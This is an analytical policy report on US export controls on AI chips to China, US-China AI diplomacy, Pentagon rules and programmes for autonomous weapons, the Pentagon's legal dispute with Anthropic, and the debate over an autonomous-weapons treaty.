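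Nvidia and AMD received notices limiting their exports in late August 2022, and the general rule followed on October 7, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Under the rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met the thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The threshold for data exchange speed was 600 gigabytes per second. This speed matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips that constantly share results.

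Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia designed the A800 for China, with the same processing power but a link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It modified the more powerful H100 in the same way to make the H800. Both modified chips were legal and still very good. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the bureau closed this gap by dropping the link-speed condition. It now relies on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The upper tier begins at a TPP of 4,800 and the lower tier at 2,400. In case sellers packaged many small chips together, the bureau also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs a licence if its density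 reaches 3.2. The same rules covered more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment controls to 21 more countries under a US arms embargo, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule. The chip performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the threshold for the lower tier. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, also below the limit. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832.

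| Nvidia chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
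| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 1,800 | Presumption of denial |

By TPP, the H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power, which makes it a poor chip for training. It is much better at running a finished model. A chip has to read a large part of the model from memory to produce each word, and the H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. A threshold based on TPP alone does not account for memory speed.

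### From the Diffusion Framework to the H200

A week before Biden left office, the bureau issued a global rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes it as an ambitious attempt to manage how AI spreads abroad. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips freely. Most other countries faced a national cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, with additional allowances for approved data centre companies. China and other countries under an arms embargo remained barred. The rule also introduced controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models.

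The argument for the framework was that chips barred from China can reach it through a third country. But the framework also limited how much computing power friendly countries could have, and many of their governments objected, as did Nvidia. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal took another 18 months.

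Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China, and Nvidia warned investors of a $5.5 billion charge. In July officials promised the licences. In August Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China in return. The deal was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act bars fees for licence applications. It also raised little money, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

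On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. The rule that followed on January 15, 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the main terms:

- The exporter certifies that there is enough supply for American buyers.
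- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips.
- The exporter checks who the customers are and guards against improper remote access.

The rule also capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. It set limits on both TPP (21,000) and memory speed, reflecting what officials had learned from the H20. The testing requirement also brings the chips into the United States, where the government can collect its 25 percent as an import tariff and avoid the ban on export taxes.

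Few licensed chips seem to have shipped. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) found in September that they were still not shipping. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. Policy had changed course three times in under a year, so a buyer planning a data centre could not rely much on either government's permission.

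### Smuggling and location checks

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

The scale of the smuggling is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors have brought some large cases. On the day Trump approved the H200, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both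 Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that, more recently, federal investigators have been examining whether sellers unlawfully rerouted chips, and that Commerce has restricted seven Asian companies.

Location checks would make smuggling harder to hide. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip can look farther away than it is if the network is slow, but it can't look closer. A server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a chip sold to Malaysia had not gone to China, without learning the chip's exact location.

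The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved in March 2026, would require such a mechanism on exported chips within a year of becoming law. Commerce could choose among several kinds, including on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only that audits be "periodic", so a dishonest owner with enough warning could move the evidence before inspectors arrived. Commerce could meet this objection by making the audits unannounced, or by choosing timed signals, which a server can send at any hour.

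Faisal reports that Nvidia will make its smaller cloud customers outside the United States adopt software that can track processors for government audits, though the law does not yet require it.

### Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

A Chinese company can also get American chips without smuggling them, by keeping them in another country. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips end up. The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Framework put this requirement in doubt, because the framework had rewritten the same part of the regulations. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance stating that the requirement still applied.

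A bureau spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified existing rules. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that Commerce created the opening and that nobody knows how many chips passed through it. The accounts are compatible. The requirement never lapsed, but the bureau took a year to tell sellers so, and the guidance let data centres keep the chips they already had.

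Renting was the larger gap, because a Chinese lab could use thousands of Nvidia chips in someone else's data centre without importing or owning any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, addresses this by regulating the chips that go into data centres. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo. An operator that takes on such customers later also needs one. Officials review applications case by case, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

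"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Running at its full 8-bit speed, a cluster of that size would need more than two years to reach Biden's old reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore strict for training but looser for running finished models, since a company could rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites.

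The rule exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This spares online shops and social media companies, but the same chips can also train language models, and the data centre operator may struggle to tell which they are being used for. The rule is otherwise broader than many companies expected. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely transit points, unless the buyer is American. Officials will have to apply this requirement carefully, because under the AI Action Plan the government also wants these countries to build on American technology.

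According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed its release. That is an odd way for an agency to announce its own rule, and it suggests that Commerce wanted some distance from it. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

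### The chip provisions in the defense bill

Congress now wants to put much of this into statute. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to keep the Gain AI Act out of the annual defense bill. In July 2026 three new measures moved into the next one, which Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, calls a new escalation in the technology rivalry. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the negotiators needed, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that he had not signalled support for them before. Faisal sets out what the measures would do:

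- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

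None of this was law in early December. Both chambers still had to vote on the package, which leaders expected to publish within days, and Trump had to sign it. The Blackwell ban would change little at first, since the administration was not approving those sales anyway. Its value is that it would stop a president from allowing the sales as a concession in a negotiation, which has been a real possibility since the H20 deal. The 30-day window may matter less, because if it works like the one for arms sales, the president could veto a resolution to block a licence.

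### Do the controls work?

Supporters say that the controls slow Chinese labs, and some of the best evidence comes from Chinese developers. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years, and pointed to the American labs' much greater computing power. In November *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas data centres.

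Sceptics can point out that four years of controls have not kept Chinese labs far from the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best public closed models. But Chinese labs had legal access to H800s, H20s and rented chips for much of those four years, so their success is weak evidence of how they would do without American hardware. The November rule is the first serious test of that, and its effects will take months to appear.

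Huang and other critics also argue that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking by handing Nvidia's customers to Huawei. They have a point about demand, since a company that cannot buy American chips will pay for worse ones and help their maker improve. Huawei's roadmap for 2026 included an Ascend chip with a TPP of about 8,000, which is half that of Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, but more than three times that of the H20.

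The argument for selling chips to China is weak because it assumes that sales would make China stop developing its own. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington was offering it. Chinese factories also lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, and customer demand can't make up for that. The controls on these machines are therefore probably more important than the controls on chips. On balance, the evidence favours keeping the chip controls, though they delay China only by months, or perhaps longer now that renting chips is harder. The repeated policy reversals have had the worst effect, because they gave Chinese companies good reason to distrust American supply while still letting many of the chips through.

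### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China made their most specific commitment on AI in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's written account, both leaders affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement, with no means of checking compliance.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. Stan reports that their talks in Beijing in May produced no signed agreement. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, and said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Such a channel could help one government convince the other that cross-border damage caused by an AI system was an accident, but only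 if officials on both sides know who will answer and what they will disclose.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19, days after the remote-access rule. Little was put in writing, though the Chinese government's account included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on CNBC the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

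Bessent's version would go much further than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But his version is vague, because a commander who switches on a weapon hours before it picks a target has arguably been involved. Until both governments publish the same wording, the Lima statement remains the firmer commitment. The chip dispute was no closer to a settlement either (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

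### The AI summits and the United Nations

The United States helped start the international summits on AI safety and then turned against much of their agenda. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, it joined 27 other countries, including China, and the European Union in declaring that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, it backed a network of government safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November.

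Vice President JD Vance changed the tone at the Paris summit in February 2025, warning against "hand-wringing about safety" and criticising Europe's regulation of American companies. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. A year later, in New Delhi, the United States signed the summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration was voluntary and focused on spreading the benefits of AI, so signing it required no concessions from the administration. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

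American policy at the UN followed the same course. In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe and trustworthy systems and passed without a vote. In August 2025 the assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI. Neither can make binding rules, but the United States still voted against approving the panel's members in February 2026. The assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other no vote.

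Trump repeated the position in Shenzhen, telling Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The administration has good reason to be wary of letting a body in which rivals vote make decisions about American companies. That concern hardly applies to a panel that only writes reports, and by opposing it Washington gave up influence over an assessment that other governments will use when they write their own rules.

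## Military AI: rules, programmes and international declarations

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is an internal directive, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a revised version in January 2023. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each strike.

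### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find targets, rank them and steer itself, but it attacks only those an operator has selected. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, used the phrase "human operator". Dropping the word "human" changed little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

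Commanders and operators of either kind of weapon must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A commander could meet the standard by deciding where, when and against what type of target to launch a weapon that then selects individual targets on its own. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

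An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means putting it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the fielding decision. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

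- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber tools or mines. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the testing rules and the law of war still apply. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of a defense bill in the U.S. Congress, would write a notification requirement for these waivers into federal law.

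### One weapon's path through the review

A drone that searches a 20-kilometre square for mobile missile launchers and attacks any it finds, with no radio link to an operator, would be autonomous under the directive. An officer chooses the type of target, but the directive does not count a type of target as a "specific target group", so the drone selects its own targets. No exemption would apply, because the drone is lethal and built for attack.

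1. Before formal development, the three officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and takes account of risks to anything that is not a target. The drone must finish its attack within a set time and area, or else break off or ask for instructions. Lawyers carry out a preliminary review.
2. Testers try the drone in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures such as decoys.
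3. Before fielding, officials examine the test results, the operators' training and whether engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers review it again.
4. If commanders later want to use the drone against supply trucks, or in a city, the change may be large enough to require both reviews again.

Nobody approves individual strikes at any of these stages. If the drone instead sent back video and waited for an operator to choose each launcher, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. A drone that could switch between the two modes would still need the review.

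The review's written requirements are demanding, but outsiders cannot tell how often officials carry it out. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon over several months whether any had done so since the revision, but officials would not say. The exemptions may cover nearly everything the military has built, or the approved weapons may be classified.

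### The rewrite Trump ordered in 2026

The directive went unchanged through 2025. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

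The memorandum doesn't specify most of what the update should contain. It calls for weapons that "respect the chain of command" and for faster adoption of AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It also cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with the guidance that listed prohibited uses.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the speed. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might close their bases to American forces in response. He added that an enemy who knew this might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident.

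Congress may limit the Pentagon's freedom to rewrite the rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defense bill that would write the human-judgment standard and the senior review into law. The draft would also require ways for operators to step in and stop a weapon, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version mostly leaves these details to the Pentagon, and negotiators had not released a final text by early December. The Senate's plan also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few people to run the required tests.

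### Maven and Replicator

Project Maven began in April 2017 with the narrow aim of training software to pick out vehicles, people and buildings in drone video faster than human analysts could. Google was one of the contractors. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter demanding that it leave the project, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

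The Pentagon expanded Maven anyway. The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen and helps officers match targets to weapons. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding.

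Maven has achieved its original aim, but it also exposes a gap in the directive. Under the directive, an officer who approves targets from a software-generated list has selected them, so the weapons that strike them are at most semi-autonomous, even if the officer spent only seconds on each. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated. CSIS's proposal makes sense because a mistake in the software can affect every weapon that relies on its list.

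In August 2023 Hicks promised that Replicator would give the military several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. By the deadline in August 2025 the military had received hundreds, far short of this main target, although Replicator did get some weapons to the forces faster than normal procurement would have.

Late in 2025 the Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for which the administration then requested more than $50 billion in its 2027 budget. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is still being planned, and an internal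 memo sets deadlines for its next steps (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A permanent command could train units and write doctrine, which Replicator was not set up to do. But frequent changes of management make it hard to hold anyone responsible for late deliveries.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

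The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic said that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

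Hegseth replied that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. On February 24, 2026, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

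American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on them or waive the review it requires. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" would therefore have left the decision on autonomous weapons almost entirely to the Pentagon. But Anthropic's limit existed only in the contract, and the company could neither see directly how the military used Claude nor block a use it had forbidden.

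Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

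Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| Measures | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ban across federal agencies; ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic; designation under a defence procurement law | Federal district court in northern California | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 procurement security law | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | Upheld, 2 to 1 (September 25, 2026) |

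In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, and officials had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after deployment. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier.

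The appeals court was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" by a contractor is not a supply chain risk under the law. CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves other contractors unsure what could get them excluded.

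The Pentagon's best argument is about the uncertainty commanders face when they depend on a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product, a concern Thayer (2026) raises in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not justify cutting the supplier off from unrelated customers. A law about hidden threats to the supply chain is also a poor fit for a company that states its limits openly in a contract.

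The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems for now, but the wider bans have no legal force while Lin's ruling stands. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal that ruling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington on October 13 to rehear its other case, arguing that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

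### What the other labs accepted

xAI accepted "all lawful use" for classified work in February 2026. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after Trump's order against Anthropic. It accepted the same general standard, but its contract says the Pentagon will not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI later added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Google reportedly agreed in April to any lawful government purpose, with a statement that it did not intend its models for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

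The weapons clause in OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives less protection than it seems to, because Pentagon policy does not require human control over individual strikes. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, which would help if a later directive were looser. The company also runs its models on its own cloud with its own safeguards, which may limit risky uses more than the contract does.

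NSPM-11 has since made restrictions harder to negotiate. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military relies on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

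The Biden administration tried to persuade other countries to adopt rules like its own. It presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and a revised text that November. The declaration asks states to:

- review new military AI for compliance with international law
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons
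- train the people who use or approve these systems
- test systems throughout their working lives
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

By late 2024, 58 states, including the United States but not China, Russia or India, had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration is a political statement rather than a treaty, so it is not legally binding, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. Each government decides for itself what counts as adequate testing or oversight. The February 2023 draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November 2023 text left this out, though Biden and Xi affirmed the principle a year later.

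The United States has meanwhile withdrawn its support from REAIM, the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

| Summit | Document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

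About 60 countries endorsed each of the first two documents, but only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the third. None was binding, so the United States gave up little freedom by signing in 2023 and 2024 and gained little by refusing in 2026, though its refusal made it easier for other governments to stay out.

### National rules or a treaty?

The United States supported UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but voted against the next one in December 2025. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, and it passed by 164 votes to 6.

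The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic counts the United States among the countries that have resisted a binding agreement since those talks began in 2014. A group of government experts was due to draft the elements of a possible agreement by the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. Members decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia alone can block a treaty under the convention. No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force in early December.

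American officials under both parties have argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that each country should apply it through its own reviews. The strongest argument for this position is that compliance with a ban would be hard to check. A software update can turn a drone that waits for an operator into one that does not, and an inspector might see no difference. The war in Ukraine has also made autonomy more valuable, because a drone that needs no radio link can keep working when the enemy jams radio signals. A country that kept to a ban could be at a serious disadvantage against one that cheated.

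Supporters of a treaty answer that governments can drop national rules too easily. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon three months to revise rules that had taken years to develop, and a US directive does not restrain Russia or China. Supporters can also cite the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. But autonomous weapons, unlike blinding lasers, are hard to define and offer a significant military advantage.

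A treaty could be close to current American policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their users cannot predict, and limiting the targets, location and duration of use for all others. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires limits on time and area and plans for stopping a weapon that does not work as intended. The ban on targeting people would be the main new restriction and the hardest for the Pentagon to accept.

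A complete ban is unrealistic, but the case for a narrow treaty is stronger than Washington acknowledges. Cheating is a real danger, but the danger was just as great under the voluntary declaration that the United States itself promoted. A treaty would at least give governments an agreed standard for judging violations, and a new defense secretary could not cancel it with a memo. The Senate's draft would provide some of the same stability sooner, though only for American forces.
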